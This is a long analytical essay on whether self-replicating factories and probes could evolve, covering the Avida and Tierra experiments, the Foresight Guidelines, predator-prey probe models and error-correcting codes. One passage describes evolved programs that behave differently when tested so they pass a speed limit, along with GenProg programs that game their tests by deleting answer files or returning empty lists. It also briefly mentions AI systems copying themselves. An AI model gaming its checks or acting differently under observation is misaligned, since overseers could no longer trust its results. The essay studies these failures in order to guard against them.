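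Freitas and Merkle conclude that random errors in a designed machine are unlikely to produce another working design, let alone a better one. They quote Yudkowsky's remark that human designs contain precise patterns that "break easily". Their conclusion does not cover replicators designed with evolutionary algorithms, because those algorithms improve a design through small changes of the same kind as copying errors.

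### A parts list or a recipe

The instructions for a factory could list its parts and how they fit together, or give the steps for building it, like a recipe. Von Neumann preferred steps. According to Freitas and Merkle, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Maynard Smith have explained why recipes help evolution. An error in an early step can change the whole body, while an error in a late step may only adjust a detail. An error in a parts list usually changes one part. Freitas and Merkle therefore suggest parts lists for replicators that should not evolve.

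A recipe also allows errors of timing. Some frogs have lost the tadpole stage and hatch as small frogs, and the Mexican axolotl, a salamander, becomes sexually mature while still in its larval form. These animals skip a stage of development and still function. The equivalent in a factory would be skipping its test run.

A short reply to Drexler, the Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, uses the pipe example to show how a brittle machine could still evolve. Variation arises in the description, so evolution depends on whether working designs are close together there. If one number sets the size of the pipe, and the building process makes the valves, fittings and supports to match, a single error changes them all, and the odds improve from one in 10^60 to one in a million. Computer-aided design files often work this way, because engineers want to resize a product by changing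 one number. The short gauge described earlier has a similar effect without any change to the blueprint, since it shrinks every part the factory measures with it.

A parts list is therefore probably safer, but it would usually be longer than a recipe for the same factory, so the copier would make more errors in it.

### How isolated are working designs?

Even if working designs are rare, a small error may still turn one into another. Thomas LaBar, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze tested this in Avida in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* They generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths and counted a program as a replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce. They found 6 replicators with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30.

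They then let each of the 170 replicators evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600. Most more than doubled their fitness, which here means roughly how fast they reproduced. About 3% did not, and the researchers call these evolutionarily sterile. Only about one random program in 18 million could replicate, but nearly all the replicators evolved into much better ones.

In a longer experiment, the researchers rewarded the 15-instruction replicators for performing logical functions. Each of the 58 evolved at least one function in at least one of its ten runs. The standard Avida ancestor, which was written by hand, did worst, evolving new functions in only one of ten runs. This fits Yudkowsky's view of human designs, but the evidence comes from only one hand-written program. Avida's language is also forgiving, since any sequence of its 26 instructions will run.

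A follow-up by the same researchers, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015), looked for a trade-off between speed and new functions. Most of the replicators belonged to a class that was good at evolving faster copying. Of the 62 in the class, 26 evolved new functions in at least one run, but only 7 did after first evolving for speed alone. Mutations that sped up copying had settled in parts of the program that new functions needed. Selection for fast copying may therefore make machines less likely to evolve new functions, which would ease concerns about increasingly complex machines but not about fast copying itself.

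Ordinary software provides a test outside these artificial worlds. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 human-written programs, 14 of which were production software. On average, 36.8% of the changes left a program that still passed all its tests, and even the most fragile program passed after 21.2% of its changes. For example, if a program sorts the left half of a list and then the right half, swapping the two steps doesn't change the result.

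Some surviving variants were better than the originals. The researchers planted a bug in each of 11 programs, produced 5,000 surviving variants of each program, and then ran a test they had held back. For eight of the programs, at least one variant had lost the bug by chance.

In Hintze's self-copying language model, by contrast, every error was fatal until he padded the program. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Schulte and colleagues moved or removed whole pieces of valid code, while Hintze's model miscopied individual characters in a program that needed almost all of them. A factory's software could be robust to one kind of error and fragile to the other. Its mechanical parts may be even more fragile than its software, because a shaft that is slightly too thick will not fit into its bearing.

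### Useful features that make errors survivable

Yudkowsky asks whether anyone has audited a replicator's design against the errors that are likely to occur. One probable error that produces a different working design might be enough for selection to act on, so the audit cannot rely on an average over all possible errors. A blueprint of 100,000 binary digits has 100,000 possible single errors, which a simulation might be able to check, but about five billion possible pairs of errors. The audit would also have to include errors in the machinery, which are harder to list.

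Several features that a manufacturer would want could make the audit harder to pass:

- Redundancy keeps a factory running when a part fails, but it also lets a spare part change without stopping reproduction. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which robots with larger genomes consistently evolved higher fitness.
- Self-repair can rescue a factory from an error that would otherwise have killed it. Schulte and colleagues describe software that catches fatal errors and carries on, or redirects an invalid memory request to a valid address.
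- Learning lets a controller compensate for a misshapen arm. The factory then works and can build more arms of the same shape.
- Adjustable settings allow for differences between one machine and the next, but an error can adjust them too.

Ellery and Eiben describe a "quandary" of this kind in their plan for the Moon. They want to fix the strengths of the connections in each machine's neural circuits before use, so that the machine cannot learn unexpected behaviour. But 3D-printed circuits vary, so the connections have to be adjusted to suit each circuit.

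The brittleness argument is probably weakest for settings, because changing one requires no new mechanism. Suppose the blueprint stores the length of the 20-day test run as an eight-bit number, 00010100. Each of the eight possible one-bit errors gives another valid length: 4, 16, 21, 22, 28, 52, 84 or 148 days. A factory with a 4-day test would copy itself in 84 days instead of 100, and its descendants would double in number relative to ordinary factories every 525 days. A limit of two offspring, stored in the same way, becomes 130 if the first bit flips. An altered tolerance might let a factory use parts it would otherwise reject and remake.

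### What selection could favour

In an industry of simple machines, selection could favour at least five kinds of behaviour that the operators would not want.

| Behaviour | An error that might cause it |
|---|---|
| Building faster with less checking | A 20-day test run lasts 4 days |
| Dropping work done for people | The offspring's blueprint omits the production line for goods |
| Taking feedstock or parts from other machines | A sorting program classes a neighbour's stock as scrap |
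| Ignoring limits on replication | A limit of 2 offspring becomes 130 |
| Passing inspection without being sound | A fault appears only after the inspection has ended |

Good evidence supports the first two. The unrolled programs in Tierra copied themselves faster partly because they checked less often whether they had finished. Schulte and colleagues describe loop perforation, in which a program skips some repetitions of a calculation to save time or energy but loses some accuracy. If a factory measured every part five times, an error that removed two measurements could have the same effect, and most parts might still be good enough.

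The main evidence that replicators can stop doing useful work is that Spiegelman's RNA lost all its genes once it no longer needed them. But none of Clark and colleagues' 500 simulated systems lost its useless payload, so the outcome depends on whether a likely error can remove the work without damaging the rest of the system.

Selection among the machines inside a factory could also eliminate some of the work they do. Freitas and Merkle cite a biologist's argument that animals had to evolve controls on cells that multiply faster by doing less work for the body. If a factory's assembly robots built their own replacements, a variant that built more robots like itself and did less of the other work might likewise spread within the factory, even if it made the factory worse at reproducing.

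### Machines that consume other machines

Tierra's parasites are evidence that replicators can come to live off their neighbours. A machine might also take others apart. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutated self-replicating space probes might prey on ordinary ones in this way, which could help to explain why nobody has seen any probes. Wiley (2011) replied in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that predators could not catch most of their prey, because the ordinary probes would be spreading outwards at full speed. Factories that stay in one place would not have this protection.

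In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) suggests that consuming another probe is probably the most energy-efficient way for a probe to copy itself. He applied a standard model of predators and prey to a network of 500 stars. In many cases both populations settled at steady levels, with large numbers of prey.

Forgan's predators lived only on other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought that a mutated probe would probably still be able to use raw materials as well. Apart from a small term for continuing mutation, which does not affect the outcome, their equations are

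dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = (A − γ)y + δxy

where x is the number of original probes and y the number of predators. The originals multiply at rate α and lose βxy to the predators. The predators gain δxy by eating them, multiply at rate A on raw materials, and break down at rate γ. If A is zero, predators become scarce whenever prey does, and the prey can recover. But if A is greater than γ, predators multiply even without prey. Once there are more than α/β of them, the originals decline, and they never recover.

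The model lets the predators multiply without limit, so they are certain to reach that number. If raw materials were limited, they might not. More fundamentally, both models begin with working predators, so they do not indicate how likely such a mutation is, and predatory probes remain a hypothesis.

Recycling may be the most likely way for factories to start dismantling working machines. Ellery and Eiben note that an evolving population on the Moon would waste materials unless something scavenged the failed machines. A factory that did this would already have the tools to take machines apart, so an error in its rule for identifying scrap might be enough to make it dismantle working ones too.

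Chen and colleagues also warn that a safeguard could make matters worse. Designers might program a probe to stop gathering resources once it had changed too much to recognise the original probes as its own kind. But linking recognition to resource gathering would make a single mutation more likely to affect both, which might produce a predator that fed only on the original probes. They advise designers to keep the two systems separate, partly because they want the probes to keep multiplying, which a manufacturer may not want. But their concern that a single error could both disable a safeguard and change behaviour would apply to factories too.

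### Would designers have prevented this?

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no wise civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might let them escape any limit on their reproduction. Frank Tipler, a physicist who thought such probes feasible, had already argued in 1980 that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and could build in restrictions that made any mutant stillborn. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole blueprint, and it almost always changes if the blueprint does.

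Wiley supports the argument with a comparison to cancer. Sending a probe to every star in the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a single malignant tumour. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject the comparison because a probe would contain many parts equivalent to cells, and complex software. They still agree with Wiley that the danger of mutation would not deter every civilisation.

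The objection is strong for changes to the blueprint. If a factory refused to build from any blueprint that failed its check, the 4-day test and the limit of 130 offspring would rarely get through. But a checksum would not detect a short gauge or a constructor that misread a correct blueprint. Wiley also expects probes to be at least as intelligent as people and to notice abnormal offspring, but an industry of simple machines could not rely on that.

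### Passing the test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which self-replicating programs got around both a limit on their replication speed and the test that enforced it. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to prevent the programs from evolving faster replication so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

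Replication speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They passed the test because they seemed not to replicate at all, but they copied themselves quickly in their normal environment, where they received other numbers.

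Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but speeds still rose. The programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that earned them extra processor time. If a program performs such a task with probability p, the chance that it runs slowly in the test and faster afterwards is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication speeds along each line of descent during normal operation and deleting any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

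Lehman and colleagues give further examples from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. Programs that passed more tests were likely to have more offspring. One program was supposed to sort lists but always returned an empty list, which the test did not count as out of order. Another deleted the files containing the correct answers, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. When the researchers limited processor time, some programs slept forever because sleeping used none.

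GenProg rewarded programs directly for passing tests, so selection for loopholes was probably stronger than it would be in a factory. Ofria's experiment is closer to the factory case, because the test only removed programs, and selection among the rest depended on how fast they copied themselves. But his programs could read the test inputs and respond to them, an advantage that a simple factory might lack.

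However, a faulty factory might pass a test without detecting it. Suppose inspectors run each new factory's cutting tools for ten minutes, and one factory has a bearing that lets the tool drift after an hour. The factory passes every time. If the bearing is quicker to make than the original and the factory's offspring inherit it, the inspection will not stop the variant from spreading.

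## What do replicator safety guidelines ask for?

The Foresight Guidelines are probably the best-known attempt to write safety rules for self-replicating machines. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded, released them for public comment in 2000. They are voluntary and concern molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that would build products with atomic precision. Most of their rules for replicators could apply equally well to a factory of ordinary size. Their rules against replicators that could survive in the wild are firm. The early versions are less firm about evolution, and the specific measures against it mainly protect the blueprint.

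### From a workshop to a scorecard

Twelve people, including Drexler and Merkle, drafted the rules at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Freitas later reviewed them, so his book with Merkle isn't an independent endorsement. The group's precedent was the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Privately funded researchers submitted their plans for review even though those guidelines didn't require them to.

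In April 2000, while the participants were still debating whether their draft was ready for wide publication, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about self-replicating technologies in *Wired* magazine. They invited him to a session in May, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7 followed in June.

In 2004 Neil Jacobstein, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, rewrote the guidelines as scorecards on which developers, companies and governments would score themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. Draft version 6 followed in April 2006 (Jacobstein, 2006, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*).

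### "Must not" and "discouraged"

In version 3.7 of its guidelines, the Foresight Institute wrote that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The next principle is milder: "Evolution within the context of a self-replicating manufacturing system is discouraged." The institute also discouraged mutation, intended or not, outside sealed laboratories. It did not explain why it forbade uncontrolled replication but only discouraged evolution, though the exception for laboratories would allow experiments with evolving machines.

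The difference could matter in practice. Suppose an industry occupies a fenced site and depends on a material that exists nowhere else. If a variant that skips its test run spreads through the site, the operators have allowed something that the Guidelines discourage, but they have not broken the "must not" rule, because no replicator has escaped.

Version 4 removed this contrast. The Foresight Institute now wanted any self-replicating machines to be "incapable of evolutionary change". But this was one of eight items on the industry scorecard, so a company could give itself no points for it and still score 35 out of 40.

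Version 3.7 also contains more specific provisions:

- Any replicated information should be error free.
- A device that carries a full description of how to make itself should encrypt that description, so that any copying error randomises the blueprint.
- Replicating systems should generate audit trails.
- Designs should have built-in safeguards, such as dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin", instructions broadcast from outside, and termination dates.

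### Which errors would these rules stop?

The provisions do much more about errors in the blueprint than about errors in the machinery.

| Provision | Error in the blueprint | Constructor misreads a correct blueprint | Error in dimensions or wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free information | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Encrypted blueprint | Usually makes it fatal | Little effect | No effect |
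| Broadcast instructions | Leaves no local copy to inherit | No effect | No effect |
| Vitamin parts | No effect | Only if the part that reads the blueprint is imported | Only for the imported parts |
| Audit trail | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |

No copying process is error free, but digital copying can come close, and encryption would deal with most of the remaining errors. Under the encryption the Guidelines describe, the flipped bit that cut the test run to 4 days would instead turn the whole blueprint into gibberish, so nobody could build a factory from it.

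Neither measure would help with the short gauge or the brass pin, because in both cases the blueprint is correct. Williams's broad definition of a gene would support counting the length of a gauge as "replicated information" too, but then no manufacturer could comply, since every new gauge differs at least slightly from the one it was copied from. Version 4 leaves this unclear, because its only example of how to make a machine incapable of evolving is the encrypted blueprint.

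Audit trails could help with all three routes, depending on what they record and whether someone reads them and acts on them. A log of which factory built which, with a checksum for each blueprint, would not reveal a factory with a short gauge. If the log included construction times, the variant that skips its test run would stand out, because it takes 80 days instead of 100. Ofria's final remedy in Avida worked similarly. The factory with the short gauge takes 99.7 days, so operators would probably miss it unless they also measured its parts with an independent instrument.

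Termination dates could either end selection or aid it, depending on how they are set. If every machine in a line stops on the same calendar date, growth and selection end together. If each machine instead stops after ten years of service, new factories must keep replacing old ones, which gives a faster-replicating variant the turnover it needs to displace the rest. An error that lengthened a factory's working life would then be an advantage even without faster replication.

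### Autonomous replicators and inherently safe ones

Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains all the fabrication machinery needed to build devices like itself, the instructions needed to direct the work, and the means of interpreting them. Version 4 had used almost the same definition for any self-replicating machine. Adding "autonomous" allowed for a second category, replicating systems that depend on outside control or supplies. Jacobstein thinks responsible organisations could make these "arbitrarily safe", and suggests uses in medicine, environmental monitoring and security.

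This definition sensibly classifies machines by how easily they could escape, but it is a poor guide to whether they could evolve. A factory that receives its blueprint from a central computer is not an autonomous replicator, because it does not contain its own instructions, but it could still make its successor's gauge too short. The definition also refers to a single device, so in an industry where several kinds of machine build one another, it might not apply to any of them, even though the industry as a whole could copy itself.

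Freitas and Merkle use a stricter standard. They define an "inherently safe" replicator as one that is designed so it cannot survive mutation or evolve, and that does not compete with living things for resources. They argue that governments should prohibit all other artificial kinematic replicators, with national and international penalties. Their separate list of requirements for an acceptable molecular factory includes "Design for Nonevolvability", which means the factory has no capacity to evolve new structures or capabilities from within.

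Read literally, their definition covers all three routes. A factory that keeps working with a heritable brass pin has survived a mutation, so it fails the standard. But the main methods they recommend for meeting it are broadcast instructions and vitamin parts, on the grounds that these make replication outside a controlled setting very unlikely. That argument addresses escape, but a variant can still spread inside the controlled setting, where every factory has access to the broadcasts and vitamins.

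Jacobstein's version 6 uses "inherently safe" more loosely, to mean safer than systems that lack redundant layers of built-in controls. Freitas and Merkle also favor layered safeguards and expect that dozens of them could make malfunctions arbitrarily unlikely. This works if the safeguards fail independently. If each of three safeguards misses a fault once in a thousand times, all three miss it once in a billion. But error correction, encryption and a checksum would all miss a short gauge every time, so using all three protects against that fault no better than using one.

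### Does manufacturing need replicators at all?

In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Drexler and Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. According to the abstract, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, the necessary machinery need not move about, use natural resources or "undergo incremental mutation".

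Early proposals described tiny robots that would copy themselves and then build products together. Drexler and Phoenix preferred a factory of machines that each do one job. Version 4 of the Guidelines adopts their argument and connects it to Merkle's idea of convergent assembly, in which small machines make small parts and larger machines join these into bigger parts, until the product is finished. The Foresight Institute says a machine removed from the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for general readers, Drexler (2004) compares the whole factory to a desktop printer with a fan and small rubber feet.

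The argument is partly economic. A machine that can find its own materials, carry its own plans and copy itself would be harder to design and less efficient than one that only makes parts, so nobody would have a commercial reason to develop a runaway replicator. Drexler considers accidents a smaller danger than what people might deliberately do with the technology.

This is a good argument against small free-living replicators, and the Guidelines accept it. Version 4 asks designers of molecular manufacturing systems not to use self-replicating machines at all. But it leaves open the case of a factory that builds another factory. Such a factory copies itself even though none of its specialised machines does, just as a bacterium copies itself though no single protein in it does. The factory's gauges and cutting tools may also affect those of the next factory. Drexler and Phoenix's design would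 prevent inheritance only if the operators also broke the line of descent, for example by building every factory in one plant with tools that none of those factories had made.

### What Congress asked for

The Guidelines had some influence on American legislation. In April 2003 Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified to the House of Representatives' science committee, and they later advised on the wording of amendments to a nanotechnology bill. The committee's summary of the hearing lists self-replicating systems among the dangers witnesses named, but only "well into the future". The House passed the bill in May by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

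The bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. It also called for a study of the need for standards or guidelines on safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, and encryption.

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which became law in December, still called for a National Research Council safety study that would consider self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release, and encryption. Freitas and Merkle complain that the final law asked only for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, but that is true only of the feasibility study. Congress also moved the safety study forward. The House had allowed up to six years, while the law made it part of a review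 due in June 2005. Neither list of topics mentions mutation or evolution.

The National Research Council held a workshop on responsible development in March 2005. The Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) focused its analysis of the subject on research into environmental, health and safety effects, such as whether inhaled carbon nanotubes harm the lungs. These were risks from materials that companies were already making.

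The version of the law in the US Code still calls only for a one-time study of whether standards are needed, and does not restrict replicating machines. Technical standards have also developed slowly. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* describes work at ISO, the international standards body, as "glacial" because its members had not ratified a definition of nanotechnology after three years.

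It is unclear whether any law, technical standard or laboratory policy in force in 2026 deals with heritable change in replicating machines. Ellery and Eiben have made an engineering proposal to use error-correcting codes to prevent lunar replicators from evolving, and a later paper, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, returns to the idea. According to *RepliBench*, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, governments and AI companies have begun to treat a different kind of replication, AI systems copying themselves across the internet, as a possible risk.

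Ordinary quality control may do more about the physical route than any rule written for replicators. A factory that has to check its gauges regularly against an independent standard will find the short gauge, even if the requirement's author never considered self-replication.

### Too early, too cautious, or too weak?

James Lewis, who helped the Foresight Institute release version 6 of its guidelines, later argued that such rules were premature. Lewis (2009) compares them with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA, a technology that already worked. Self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away, and none of the research needed in the following decade depended on having rules about escaped replicators. Lewis also thought that the focus on replicators drew attention away from consequences that might be more serious, such as mass surveillance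 and the loss of most people's jobs.

Lewis seems to have been right about the timing, since no one has yet built a machine that copies itself completely from raw materials. The Guidelines anticipated this objection, saying that discussion of specific proposals "must begin somewhere". The case for starting early is stronger for heritable errors than for escape. A manufacturer can fence in a finished factory, but the format of its blueprint and the source of its gauges are chosen during design, and changing them after a thousand factories exist would be expensive.

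The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, found the Guidelines "a bit too cautious" but added that people could relax them with experience, as they had relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA. Freitas and Merkle point out that industry has long relied on living replicators, including the engineered bacteria that have made human insulin since 1982. Bacteria mutate and evolve, so a legal ban on all machines capable of evolving would hold machines to a stricter standard than microbes. The stricter standard may be reasonable while nobody has experience controlling such machines, but the industrial use of bacteria suggests that some capacity to evolve can be tolerable if operators watch for it.

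Kurzweil has a different objection. He expects that defending against hostile replicators will eventually require defensive ones, because other machines could not reach every place in time. He concedes that such a system could attack what it was meant to protect, as the immune system does in autoimmune disease. Version 6 allows for defensive replicators if they are not autonomous.

The most practical criticism of the Guidelines is that nobody has to obey them. The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt (2006), in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, points out that the scorecards don't tell anyone what to do with a score. She also sees a conflict between wanting specific rules and wanting minimal regulation, because detailed rules tend to grow long. She proposes instead an international body, set up by treaty, with the exclusive right to produce self-replicating machines. It would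 run competing laboratories, sell the products to its members and inspect companies in member countries. This would settle who may build replicators, but the laboratories would still need technical rules to prevent inherited errors. Rothblatt also wants the body to have a profit motive so that its managers will take risks, which could encourage them to accept faster factories with less testing.

Jacobstein admits that enforcement will always be imperfect and that a determined adversary could get around most controls. Version 6 suggests random inspections, insurance requirements and legal penalties, and warns that overly strict rules could drive research underground.

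Determined adversaries matter less for accidental evolution, because nobody is trying to cause it. But manufacturers score themselves, and even one that wants to follow the rules could miss a problem. If all its factories had slightly short gauges, it could compare every blueprint with the original, find no errors, and in good faith give itself five out of five for being incapable of evolutionary change.

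## Can error correction keep blueprints and parts true to the original?

Standard error-correcting codes can keep a blueprint unchanged for more generations than any industry is likely to need, as long as the machinery that applies them works. Nothing equivalent exists for parts, which always differ slightly from one another. A factory can still keep many physical faults from reaching its offspring if it builds from standard pieces that fit together in only one way, or measures its work against a reference made outside its lineage.

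*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on self-replicating machines, similarly assigns errors in information to coding and physical errors to measurement, feedback control and testing. A replicator needs both kinds of correction. Kowald's probes, for example, wear out over the generations even though their data stay perfect.

### Repairing the blueprint

The simplest code is repetition. A factory stores three copies of its blueprint and, wherever they differ, uses the value that two of them share. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, this majority vote fails only where two copies are wrong in the same place, which happens for about 3 bits in 10^12. With five copies, three must be wrong in the same place, which happens for about 1 bit in 10^17. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies for their lunar machines because the Space Shuttle carried five computers.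 They also mention *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that survives intense radiation with the help of four to ten copies of its genome.

The factory must correct all its copies of the blueprint every time it reproduces. If it passed them on uncorrected for 1,000 generations, about one bit in a thousand would be wrong in each copy, and a majority vote among three copies would give the wrong value for about 3 bits in a million.

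A parity bit takes much less space but only detects errors. It is an extra bit that makes the number of 1s even. The 20-day test run in the earlier example is 00010100 in binary, which has two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If one bit flips and the test run becomes 4 days (00000100), the number of 1s is odd, so the factory can detect the error but not which bit flipped. If two bits flip and the test run becomes 5 days (00000101), the number is even again and the error goes undetected.

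A Hamming code uses several parity bits to find the error. The (7,4) version adds three check bits to every four bits of data:

- Check 1 covers data bits 1, 2 and 4.
- Check 2 covers data bits 1, 3 and 4.
- Check 3 covers data bits 2, 3 and 4.

If data bit 1 flips, checks 1 and 2 fail and check 3 passes. No other single error gives that pattern, so the factory can flip bit 1 back. But if data bits 1 and 2 both flip, checks 2 and 3 fail, which is also the pattern for an error in data bit 3 alone. The factory then flips bit 3, which leaves three wrong bits, and all three checks pass.

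Reed-Solomon codes work on groups of bits, usually eight-bit bytes. The version that Ellery and Eiben describe adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data and can repair up to 16 wrong bytes anywhere in the resulting 255-byte block. A byte counts as one error however many of its bits are wrong, so the code copes well with damage concentrated in one place, such as a scratch.

| Code | Extra storage | What it can repair | Failures if one bit in a million is wrong |
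|---|---:|---|---|
| Three copies | 200% | One wrong copy of each bit | 3 in 10^12 bits |
| Five copies | 400% | Two wrong copies of each bit | 1 in 10^17 bits |
| Hamming (7,4) | 75% | One wrong bit in seven | 2 in 10^11 groups of four bits |
| Reed-Solomon (255,223) | 14% | 16 wrong bytes in 255 | Fewer than 1 in 10^60 blocks |

Spacecraft often nest one error-correcting code inside another. Ellery and Eiben point out that designers can repeat this to reach any error rate they want, though this takes more memory. They also cite an estimate that the resources needed for error correction grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially.

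The failure rates in the table assume that errors occur independently. When the calculated rate is as low as one in 10^60, something else will go wrong first. For example, a faulty memory chip could corrupt every copy in the same place, or a defective decoder could write wrong values into a correct blueprint.

### Stopping when the blueprint is wrong

A factory that detects an error in its blueprint can repair it and continue, or it can refuse to build from that blueprint, which ends its line of descendants unless someone supplies a good copy. An industry can survive losing an occasional factory, so it can use both methods. Each factory repairs what it can, then checks the result and stops if it still doesn't match the original.

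Freitas and Merkle describe using a checksum as an activation key. The replicator calculates the checksum from its blueprint and, if the result is wrong, halts construction, marks itself for disposal or even destroys itself.

At the error rate Ellery and Eiben would like, about one in a million copies of a billion-bit blueprint would contain an error. Their formula for the lunar plan gives about 2.4 million units, so about two would receive an altered blueprint. Both would probably have few or no descendants, since two-thirds of all units belong to the last generation.

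A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a badly damaged blueprint has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching the original's checksum. The checksum would almost certainly catch both errors. If a trillion copies were all corrupted, about 233 would pass. A cryptographic hash works the same way but is longer and much harder to fool deliberately. With a 256-bit hash, the expected number of passes among a trillion bad copies is less than 10^-65.

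Where the correct hash comes from matters more than how long it is. If each factory calculates a new hash from its own blueprint and passes it to its offspring, an altered blueprint will come with a matching hash. Digital signatures avoid this problem. The operators sign the original blueprint with a secret key that only they hold, and every factory carries a public key that can verify signatures but not create them, so a factory cannot produce a valid signature for an altered blueprint. A copying error in the public key is also fairly safe, because it would almost certainly make the factory reject good blueprints rather than accept bad ones.

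The encryption that the Foresight Institute recommended can have a similar effect without a separate check, but only some kinds of encryption turn a copying error into gibberish. In many common schemes, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips one bit of the decrypted file, so one copying error could still change a 20-day test run to a 4-day one. The designers would need a scheme in which every decrypted bit depends on every encrypted bit.

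Even then, a constructor might waste metal trying to follow a meaningless blueprint, so a hash or signature is still useful. The designers should also apply the error-correcting code after encryption. The factory can then repair small errors before it decrypts the file, and only errors it can't repair turn the blueprint into nonsense.

### Slowed or halted?

Ellery and Eiben's plan uses multiple copies and nested codes as the first layer of defence, and also restricts learning and supplies. Even with coding, the error rate is never zero, so some errors will eventually get through if the population keeps growing. In that case, they write, "we have slowed evolution rather than halted it". They think replicators could be designed so that every mutation causes a breakdown, but leave this for further research.

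Caution is warranted for codes that only repair errors. Adding a signature or checksum makes the remaining risk from random bit errors tiny. At the desired error rate, a million factories that each build one replacement a year would produce about one altered blueprint a year. A badly altered one would get past a 32-bit checksum about once in 4 billion years. Any practical danger would come from failures of the checking machinery.

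In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery notes that error-correcting codes would also suit interstellar probes, but cutting off centrally supplied materials would not, because a probe has to carry its protection with it.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) rely on a different protection, sending replicating probes directly to every reachable galaxy. They do not analyse copying errors. They estimate that a probe's blueprints and software would weigh no more than a few grams, which suggests that spare copies would add little weight. They also say that the programming could remain unchangeable, but do not explain how.

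Their main argument about evolution is that there would be very few generations. The economist Robin Hanson had predicted that colonists who spread in short hops would evolve towards rapid, wasteful expansion. But if most probes fly straight to their destinations, every colony may be at most two steps from the original civilisation, so such behaviour has little opportunity to evolve.

Having few generations limits selection, but it doesn't limit the number of errors. The fastest version of the plan requires about 165 billion probes. If one blueprint in a million were altered, about 165,000 probes would carry an error. Most of these would probably fail or behave normally, but a single badly altered probe could start a colony in a galaxy with no other probes to compete with it. The designers would therefore want to check every blueprint before launch.

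### When the checker fails

A self-replicating factory builds the checking machinery for its offspring, so the checker can go wrong like any other part. A checker that always reports a match provides no protection. If checking takes time, a factory that skips it may reproduce faster.

Selection favours skipping the check more strongly when the check prevents fewer bad offspring. If a factory copies itself in 100 days and one blueprint in a million has an error that would ruin the offspring, catching those errors benefits the line only if the check takes less than about six seconds. Good error correction makes such errors rare, so it weakens the selection that would otherwise preserve the checker.

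An ordinary computer can calculate the hash of a billion-bit blueprint in about a second, so a factory with modern electronics would gain nothing by skipping this check. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines might gain something, since they would make their own vacuum tubes and use simple circuits. But even if the check took an hour, lineages that skipped it would need about 660 years to double in number relative to those that kept it.

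Inspection of parts is more vulnerable because it is slower. If 10% of uninspected offspring never worked, inspection would have to take less than about eight days to be worth the delay, but the test run in the earlier example took 20 days.

Hintze describes the same balance in general terms. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to lower mutation rates until the disadvantages of greater accuracy outweigh the benefits. That balance can change in cancer, where Ellery reports that natural selection favours cells that have lost their DNA repair mechanisms. He also considers limiting replication with devices that count generations, but warns that they are vulnerable to a similar runaway.

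If each factory checks the blueprint's original signature before it builds, permanently losing the checker takes several failures. When only the checker is defective, the blueprint still describes a working one, so the factory's offspring will have it. If the blueprint has also been altered to shorten the test run, the offspring will detect the alteration and stop. The alteration can last only if it also disables the checker. If, for illustration, one factory in 10,000 has a defective checker, one blueprint in a million is altered, and one alteration in a thousand disables the checker, a lasting failure would occur about once in 10^13 builds.

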